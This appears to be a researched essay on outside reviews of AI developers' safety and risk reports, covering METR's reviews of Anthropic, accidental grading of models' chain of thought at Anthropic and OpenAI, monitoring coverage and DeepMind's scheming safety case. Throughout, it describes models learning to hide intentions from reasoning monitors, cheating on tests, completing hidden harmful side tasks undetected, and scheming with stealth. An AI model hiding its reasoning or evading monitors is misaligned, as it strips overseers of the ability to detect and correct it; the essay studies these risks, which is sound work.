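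A small error in estimating how much more efficient training has become could hide the need for a new assessment. Anthropic stated that its risk report would not cover a new model whose initial training brought gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computation over the previous model. Suppose a developer doubles its computation and estimates that its methods have become twice as efficient. It would then report a fourfold increase, and the old assessment would still apply. If the methods are actually three times as efficient, the increase is sixfold and the developer needs a new assessment.

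The public cannot check this estimate either, because Anthropic redacted it. METR said the redacted estimates and some details about the later model Opus 4.1 were the only hidden material that affected its assessment of Anthropic's claims. On this point readers depend on METR, which depended on Anthropic. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case had the same weakness, although METR told its readers that it was relying on Anthropic.

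### What a questionnaire can catch

METR uncovered the mistake about the chain of thought by asking a precise question, which Anthropic's staff then investigated, rather than by looking at training records itself. The corrected answer is still an attestation, but the investigation makes it a better one.

This works well against honest mistakes, which may be the most common kind. In a large company, the person who fills in a form often doesn't know what another team did. A request for evidence might also have exposed the mistake in the Boeing engineer's email about MCAS. The method also requires few resources. More of the checking could happen at the outset if a checklist included fields for who supplied each answer and which records they consulted.

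METR's staff also engaged with the argument in a way that the Nimrod's reviewers had not. An earlier version of their review raised 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version raises nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others.

But a dishonest developer could have repeated that the pressure was negligible, and METR would have had little to check this against except one employee's word. When it published the review, METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them. Letting all staff read the answers gives some protection against lying, but it did not catch this mistake, which Anthropic says was found through METR's questions.

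The Japanese regulator could check more of what Chubu told it because it could ask for an outside contractor's reports. AI developers do most of their training in-house, so there may be no copy of the records outside the company for a reviewer to ask for.

### Confidentiality and the right to publish

METR reviewed the risk report under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, which gave Anthropic the right to read the review before publication. METR considered this reasonable because the material was sensitive. It had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions. Anthropic asked for no changes and agreed to link to the review.

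METR's second job was to comment on what Anthropic removed from the public version of the report. It considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had redacted details of how it filtered data and trained its models, how successive models differed, and how its internal research was going. METR thought the cuts were small and justified. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut in the text, so readers know which parts of the argument they are missing.

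A financial conflict of interest is less of a concern with METR than with a paid consultant. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from Anthropic stressed that METR had no financial relationship with the company. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. If METR needs this access for its next project, it has some reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

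### Later uses of the questionnaire

METR soon used similar assurances in evaluating another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It added the assumption that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety work at OpenAI. Under the summary of OpenAI's answers, METR wrote that it had not independently verified them and was assuming they were true.

One of those answers concerns how well people can monitor the reasoning of "GPT-5", although the evaluation covered the newer model. This may be a slip in the summary, but it shows how easily text from one assessment can remain in the next. Boeing's safety assessment similarly kept the figure of 0.6 degrees.

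In February and March 2026, METR ran a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the AI agents each company used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its own confidential information METR could publish.

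None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and in response METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. But a company could withdraw silently at any time before approving any of its information for publication, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and said that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the process.

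The exercise included a questionnaire, and in June 2026 OpenAI gave METR updated answers to its key claims for an evaluation of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reusing the questions saves effort and makes changes between models easier to spot, if someone checks every answer again. The answers mattered more than usual because METR could not get a robust measurement of the model's abilities from its own tests.

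The terms were also stricter than in the four-company exercise. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR (2026) wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of this review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential material. METR accepted this because it wanted developers to share technical details, and because it could try out methods of outside evaluation without first negotiating a formal oversight role. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

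## Training records: finding out whether models were graded on their reasoning

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally let graders see the written reasoning of models in training. Anthropic had earlier corrected its answer to METR about this for Claude Opus 4, but it didn't publish a measure of how strong the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been. In the 2026 disclosures both companies gave numbers, so an outsider can work out what it would have taken to catch the errors earlier.

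### Why developers try not to grade the reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is an easy way to catch it cheating. In one study, OpenAI gave a model partly written software and told it to make all the tests pass. A second model read the first model's reasoning and actions, and was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. But according to *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi's commentary on the study, the researchers also found that under enough training pressure, models learn to keep their intentions out of their reasoning and still cheat.

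Suppose a model cheats in 100 attempts and writes down its plan in 90 of them. A grader that reads the reasoning marks down those 90 but misses the cheating in the other ten, so those score higher. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it. A safety argument that relies on reading the chain of thought therefore depends on the premise that no grader saw it during training.

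A small programming error can make that premise false. Each training task runs inside an RL environment, software that sets the task, collects the model's output and passes it to a grader. The software has to remove the reasoning from the output before passing it on. If it doesn't, the program still runs and the scores may look normal. When the grader is a model, it may then mark an attempt down for something in the reasoning, even though nobody asked it to.

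### The errors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, states the premise with two exceptions. Anthropic had used transcripts from earlier models as training examples, and some of the filters that selected them had access to the reasoning. A technical error had also given the scoring software access to the reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes (attempts at a task). The faulty environments covered operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

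A separate error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6, exposing the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing this first error. The larger error went undetected through the training of three models.

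Anthropic revised its figures in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates the share of episodes used in training that had leaked reasoning to a grader. The share was 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. For newer models, it was 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The April figure for Mythos Preview may be higher because it also counted episodes that Anthropic generated but did not train on.

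Redwood later wrote that all three earlier models had their reasoning exposed in 8% of episodes. Anthropic had given that figure only for Mythos Preview, and its later estimate for Opus 4.6 is 40 times smaller.

The August estimates are lower bounds because they include only the leaks that Anthropic had found, and there may be others. The company wrote that it had believed it had removed almost every source of leakage, but then discovered more.

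Outside reviewers could not determine from Anthropic's August report whether models were graded on their reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had no training records to compare with its figures.

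### How many episodes an auditor has to read

The Redwood post suggests a simple audit, in which someone reads 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If a share p of episodes is faulty, the chance that n random samples contain no faulty one is

(1 − p)^n

If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 randomly chosen episodes include no faulty ones is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%, so an audit of that size would almost certainly have found the error in Mythos Preview. But if only 0.01% are faulty, the same audit has a 1% chance of finding the fault. An auditor who wants a 95% chance needs to read about 30,000 episodes, which would take 500 hours at one minute each.

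| Share of episodes that are faulty | Source of the figure | Chance that 100 samples miss the fault | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April | 0.02% | 36 |
| 5.1% | Mythos Preview, August | 0.5% | 58 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 6% | 110 |
| 1.4% | Opus 4.7 | 24% | 213 |
| 0.27% | Opus 4.8 | 76% | about 1,100 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August | 82% | about 1,500 |
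| 0.01% | Upper limit for the first error in Opus 4.6 | 99% | about 30,000 |

An audit of 100 samples would therefore have worked well for Mythos Preview, but would probably have missed the leakage in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Webull reports that Anthropic now aims to keep leakage below 0.1% of episodes. To show with 95% confidence that it has met that target, an auditor would have to read about 3,000 samples without finding a leak, by the 3/n rule of thumb used for the Nimrod's flying hours.

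An auditor can improve the chance of finding a fault by choosing where to look. Suppose a fault affects 0.01% of all episodes, and the affected episodes all fall in the last 1% of training. Then 1% of the episodes there are faulty, and sampling 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty episode. The Redwood post also recommends extra attention to the end of training because that part may have an unusually large influence on the finished model.

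Sampling by environment could be more efficient still. A programming error in an environment will often affect every episode it produces, so checking one episode from each environment could reveal the error, even in environments that are rarely used. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and reviewed them, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. More than 10% of those in use had some fault, such as a wrong setting, a broken task or a scoring rule that the model could cheat. Most of these faults may have had nothing to do with exposed reasoning.

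The arithmetic also assumes that the reader recognises a fault on seeing it. Someone checking whether the scores are fair could read a transcript with the reasoning left in and not see a problem. The Redwood post makes the same point and says the audit would have worked only if someone had told the reader that graders must not see the reasoning.

The post guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken about two weeks of work. The post calls this part wild speculation, but even ten times as much work would be little for a company that trains frontier models.

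### Changing the reasoning and grading again

The Redwood post also proposes a test that a computer can run on a very large number of episodes. The tester takes a finished episode and changes the reasoning but not the model's actions or answer. The grader then scores both versions. If the grader has no access to the reasoning, the change should not affect the score.

If the grader is an ordinary program, one changed score is usually enough to prove the fault. If the grader is a model, it may score the same text differently each time, so the tester first has to grade unchanged attempts several times to learn how much the scores normally vary. The result also depends on what the tester changes. If a grader reads the reasoning, altering a few words might not affect its score, but adding a sentence in which the model being graded admits to cheating is more likely to.

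This test is more convincing than asking the programmers, because it measures how the grader responds. But it can easily miss an effect if the grader sees the reasoning and nearly always ignores it. Suppose that seeing the reasoning moves the score by one point in only 1% of attempts, always in the same direction. The average effect is then 0.01 points. If scores for identical attempts vary with a standard deviation of one point, the tester needs about 80,000 pairs to detect that effect at two standard errors. To find out only whether the reasoning reached the grader, a developer could search the grader's input for text copied from the reasoning, which works however little the reasoning affects the score.

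### OpenAI's scan of its past training

The same Redwood post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of grading. Its authors had seen OpenAI models write openly that they intended to misbehave, and had heard that staff were working hard to protect the reasoning. This evidence was reasonable but partly hearsay, and OpenAI soon found that it had made the same kind of mistake.

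OpenAI built a system that automatically detects graded reasoning and used it to scan the records of earlier training runs. It found that graders had read the reasoning of several released models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI investigated whether this had done harm and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that conclusion. OpenAI had shared a draft with Redwood a week before and changed it in response to the most important criticisms. Redwood said in the review that it would like to do more such work for AI companies, so it had some reason to be polite, but it still raised several serious objections.

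OpenAI had two lines of evidence. The first came from comparing graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two "blind" graders with slightly different instructions did, so seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores.

The second was OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has published data and code for its monitorability tests, so other researchers can repeat some of them, although a few depend on private data.

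Redwood considered this moderately strong evidence. It rules out a large effect on the graders, which had been a real possibility. But the comparison between graders is fairly coarse. If two blind graders disagree 3% of the time because of their wording, an extra 1% caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed. Over a very large training run, a bias that small might still change what the model writes.

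To show how this could happen, Redwood imagined a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and a grader that penalizes the model only when it does so. The model gradually stops mentioning the desire but otherwise reasons as before, so its monitorability score does not change. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

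Redwood miscalculated the share of episodes affected in this scenario. Multiplying 1.5% by 0.1% gives 15 episodes in a million, not 150. The higher figure would be right if the grader reacted in 1% of the affected episodes. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have included ten trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The pressure would have fallen on about 150 million tokens in the imagined scenario and 1.5 billion in the 1% case. Redwood thought the higher amount could exceed the amount of training in almost all the research on how quickly grading spoils a model's reasoning. The correction weakens the imagined scenario but not the general objection, because OpenAI's comparison could not rule out the 1% case either.

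OpenAI had also run experiments in which it deliberately graded models on their reasoning, to see how much grading it took to change particular features, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more episodes than had been graded by accident for any released model. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the features OpenAI tested. But rare remarks about bad motives may respond to training at a different speed, and Redwood asked OpenAI to test something closer to them.

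Redwood said the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would have felt on learning of the accident. It estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading had taught the models to suppress remarks about power-seeking or similar subjects. Even if it had, Redwood expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts to do serious damage, because a model usually has to think about a harmful action to carry it out. Suppression would be more likely to hide evidence of the model's motives, which researchers would want whether or not the model acted on them.

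### Three standards for undisclosed facts

In its first draft, Redwood complained that OpenAI had left out crucial information, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. OpenAI still kept some facts secret, chiefly the total amount of reinforcement learning, which determines how much a weak bias could matter. OpenAI's staff know the figure but treat it as commercially sensitive.

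Redwood described three ways to judge a document with such gaps. One is to assume that the missing facts support the company's conclusion. By that standard, OpenAI's argument looked very reasonable. Another is to give no weight to statements that the company does not support. Redwood mostly used this standard, and the argument then looked somewhat weaker, because in several places OpenAI's staff say that something is fine without showing why.

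The strictest approach is to ask whether the published evidence would convince someone who thought the company had selected it to look good. Redwood said OpenAI's evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to such a person, and that OpenAI would need to share more before anyone could rely less on trusting the company.

The choice between these standards can decide the outcome of a review. At Hamaoka, the regulator in effect assumed the best about how Chubu had picked its simulations. A reviewer who assumed the worst would have suspected that the company had run more than 20 for each earthquake and asked for the rest. But if reviewers apply the strictest standard to every voluntary disclosure, a company that expects no credit for partial openness may disclose nothing. Redwood could examine OpenAI's mistake only because OpenAI chose to publish it. The strictest standard makes more sense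 when a reviewer has the power to demand the missing facts, or when a release depends on the answer.

### Signs of damage

OpenAI's earlier study, as thezvi describes it, shows that a model can learn to hide its intentions if the training pressure is strong enough. It does not show whether the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI applied that much pressure.

Anthropic has some evidence about Mythos Preview itself, but it is hard to interpret. In April the company said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected how the model reasons. It had also tested the model with a harmful side task, as it had with Opus 4. In transcripts with long reasoning, earlier models had almost never completed the side task undetected, but Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed the leak had substantially damaged people's ability to monitor the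 model through its reasoning.

That may well be right, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than the models before it, and a more capable model might keep secrets better without any grading error. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by retraining the model with the error fixed, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Instant, though retraining a model of this size would be very expensive.

Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview did not depend heavily on the reasoning being honest. The company wrote that it had little confidence in any leading model to give a complete account of its thinking. Its argument relied on a weaker claim, that if a topic is missing from the written reasoning, the model is probably not doing complicated step-by-step thinking about it. Researchers at Redwood expect grading to mainly affect what a model chooses to write down, and to affect much less what it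 needs to write down to complete a hard task. If so, the weaker claim can still hold after some accidental grading. But it gives little assurance that the model hasn't left out something simple, such as a motive.

A model could also learn to hide things even if its developer kept every grader away from its reasoning. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used transcripts from older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the earliest of these models had been under pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and later models may have learned to imitate this. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. Redwood adds that rewarding a model for what its final answers look like can change how it reasons, even if the grader sees only those answers.

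Redwood thinks either of these effects could easily matter more than the small share of episodes that OpenAI graded by accident, and it warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on the accidents. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, similarly suspects that Anthropic's Claude models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, mostly because Claude models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answer, so training on the answers shapes both. A reviewer who wants to rely on a model's reasoning therefore has to ask whether a grader ever saw that reasoning, and also where the model's training examples came from and how the developer graded the models that wrote them.

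## Claude Opus 4.6: coverage figures and a staff survey as evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6, making much the same argument as it had for Opus 4. To support the argument, the company had scanned its training environments for harmful incentives, monitored coding work done with the model, and asked employees what the model could do. METR reviewed the report and found gaps in all three.

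Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its sabotage risk report on 11 February and answered questions on more than two dozen points. METR sent its criticisms two weeks later, and Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version, and a second review covers the revised one. In the second, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections but kept its points about the scan, the monitoring and the survey. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the reviews or veto them, but METR only made the wording of one minor point less revealing.

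### What 96% coverage means

Anthropic used an AI model to search its RL environments for tasks that reward seeking power or trying to reshape the world. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that staff then did a basic check of that 4% by hand to see whether they looked more worrying than the rest. METR first rated the lack of information about the scan a significant issue, then lowered it to a minor one after Anthropic described the results, the human check and some further scans.

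The scan therefore covered 96% of environments, which may not be 96% of training episodes. Suppose there are 1,000 environments and the scan fails on 40. If each of the 40 supplies 6,000 episodes and each of the others supplies 1,000, the unscanned environments account for 20% of all episodes.

It also matters whether the unscanned environments resemble the others. If the scan failed at random and found five bad environments among 960, the remaining 40 should contain about 0.2 bad ones on average. But software often fails on unusually long or complicated inputs, and Anthropic had named highly complex environments as ones that might one day reward power-seeking directly. If the scan failed on those, a clean result for the other 96% would be weak evidence that they were clean too. METR gives no reason for the failures. The human check was useful because it looked for differences between the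 unscanned environments and the rest.

METR has had the same problem with missing data in its own research. Its study of how much AI speeds up software developers required them to do some tasks without AI. METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was likely too low.

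A bad environment that the developer rarely uses may have little effect. However, Anthropic thought dangerous goals were most likely to arise if a model learned to cheat on complex tasks and the cheating then generalised into something worse. If that can happen, the damage from a bad environment may not be proportional to its share of training.

The scan could also have missed problems in the environments it did cover. METR recommended asking the scanning model more explicitly what each scoring rule rewards, using several different models, and having people verify their judgements. A scanner that recognises 80% of bad environments and runs on 96% of them would find about 77% of them. It would find none that are missing from the company's list, just as no check of the Nimrod's hazard list could find hazards missing from that list. The scanner also finds only the kind of fault it looks for,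 whereas Anthropic's review of its environments two months later was broader.

### Monitoring a tenth of the coding work

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code to have the model write and run software. METR put monitoring coverage for this tool at 10%. It did not specify whether that meant 10% of sessions, users or something else, or how Anthropic had chosen the 10%.

If Anthropic monitored a random tenth of sessions, its chance of catching a type of bad behaviour at least once would depend on how many sessions the behaviour occurred in, as the table shows. Two of the columns assume a monitor that recognises the behaviour half the time, as one of Anthropic's monitors did in an early test.

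| Sessions with the behaviour | 10% monitored, perfect monitor | 10% monitored, monitor catches half | All monitored, monitor catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |

A 10% sample is enough to find a habit, such as a shortcut the model takes in hundreds of sessions. It is also enough for an audit for graded reasoning. But the sabotage report also covers rare, serious acts, such as planting a single security hole in the company's code, and a 10% sample would probably miss one of those. METR recommended raising coverage to nearly 100%.

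An overall percentage can also hide a whole category of activity that nobody monitors. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when testing began. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

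### Problems disclosed only to METR

Anthropic again tested whether its model, Opus 4.6, could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. It reported that the model was significantly better at this than earlier models when told to do it. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported.

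The mistake had made the model look more dangerous than it was, so correcting it left METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide a side task. But the mistake also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments. That seems right to me, since a faulty procedure can just as easily make a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic had not published a score for another test, which measured whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. It had written only that it had failed to get the model's best performance and so had little confidence in the result. METR asked for the score, and Anthropic confirmed that it was low. After Anthropic added information to the revised report, METR dropped the point.

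Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that it was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals. METR became more doubtful of this after seeing private information about the changes in scale and training. It thought the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to offer much assurance, though in its second review it said only that they were "plausibly" too large. Readers can't check this judgement because the details are confidential.

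### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher rested mainly on a staff survey. According to the risk report, none of the 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

According to the system card, the technical document Anthropic released with the model, three people at first said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers to no after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result. It also thought the follow-up might have pressured the five, but could not tell how much without a fuller description of it.

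One innocent explanation is that people misread the question, which was easy to do because it combined a standard of performance, a deadline and tools that did not exist yet, and that a conversation cleared this up. But METR mentions no follow-up with the 11 people who had said no from the start, and some of them could also have misread it.

Following up with only one side biases the count even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose four of the 16 believe that the model could replace a junior researcher. One of them misreads the question and answers no, while two of the other 12 misread it and answer yes, so the first count is five. If the company goes back to those five, the two who misread the question correct themselves and the count falls to three. Nobody goes back to the believer who answered no, so the final count is below the true figure of four.

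Pressure would lower it further. An employee who gets a follow-up question after an inconvenient answer may guess which answer the company would prefer, or may doubt their own judgement after learning that most colleagues disagreed. Anthropic could have reduced both problems by asking all 16 a clearer question, collecting the answers anonymously, and publishing the counts from before and after.

The sample was also small. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, the share of all employees who would say yes could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. With the original five yes answers, the estimate is 31%, and the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 59%.

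The safety argument depends on what the model can do, and even a perfect survey would measure only what employees believe about that. If two people had really got the model to do a junior researcher's work, the failure of 14 colleagues to do the same would be weak evidence that the model couldn't do it. The most useful follow-up would have been to ask those two for a demonstration. METR recommended replacing the survey with more rigorous tests, which it thought were still feasible for models of this ability.

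### METR's verdict on automated research

In May 2026 METR published a harsher review of a section in another Anthropic document, the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the trouble again came from a staff survey. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a survey of 16. If 15 people say no and one leaves the question blank, counting the blank as a no gives an upper limit of 17% on the share who would say yes, while counting it as a yes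 gives 26%.

METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation, even though AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it replaced the researchers.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR's confidence about the sabotage report similarly depended on weeks of public use without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

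METR wrote a second review to cover Anthropic's planned changes to the section, and advised readers to start with the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report still relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### "Less than 2" and "about 2"

By August 2026 Anthropic was asking how much AI sped up its research, as well as whether a model could replace a researcher. In its next Risk Report, it told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also lowered its confidence in that assessment because, as Webull reported, its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that better models no longer scored noticeably higher.

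The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The two descriptions leave quite different impressions, though both are accurate, since the gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

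METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's own estimate

METR based that review on a much larger investigation, which it describes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews, compared with one in the 2025 review. Anthropic also gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, headcounts,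 staff surveys and internal analyses.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa points out that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

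The estimate also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are counted. METR offered two possible reasons: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Including unreleased models has the opposite effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make that explanation harder to defend. Outsiders who track only released models are missing the most recent ones.

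METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR also looked at informal polls that Anthropic's staff answered with emoji reactions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, respondents thought on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

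A twelvefold productivity gain for individual staff may only double the company's rate of progress. Suppose an improvement takes 100 days, with 55 spent on staff's own work and 45 on waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the work 12 times faster but leaves the waiting unchanged, the improvement takes about 50 days. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a related point about an earlier figure. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

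METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but it did not re-measure what the models could do. It worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Any error in Anthropic's benchmark scores would have carried over into METR's estimate. Anthropic also withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

The public has much less evidence than METR had. thezvi quotes METR as saying that its full report was about 100 pages long and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

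Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't rule out showing it to a second group of outsiders in confidence. thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena the evidence.

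## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case: a review from public documents

In April 2026, outside reviewers published an assessment of a Google DeepMind safety case. They worked almost entirely from public documents, whereas METR had read Anthropic's confidential draft and questioned Anthropic staff. The reviewers could still look up the support given for each premise, and they found that two important premises had much less support than the safety case suggested.

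### The two abilities a scheming model would need

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Because it is hard to prove that a model has no such aims, Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, could not cause severe harm even if it had them.

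*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety case as a two-step argument. First, to cause severe harm, a model with bad aims would need both stealth to match the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use facts about its own situation. Second, tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

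Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the tests. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking the company's rules, provided an overseer doesn't catch it. A test of situational awareness might require the model to realise that it can change a setting that restricts what it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each test 50 times and never succeeded on eight of the 11 situational awareness tests. It did poorly on three of the five stealth tests, but succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time on the other two, which was similar to human performance.

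Requiring two abilities gives the argument some protection against a bad test. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of wrongly finding that the model lacks the ability. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sets are wrong is 1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could cause severe harm without having both abilities. The argument then has about an 11% chance of failing (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), and perfect tests would lower that by less than one percentage point. With these numbers, a reviewer would do better to check the premise that severe harm requires both abilities than to check the tests.

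### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

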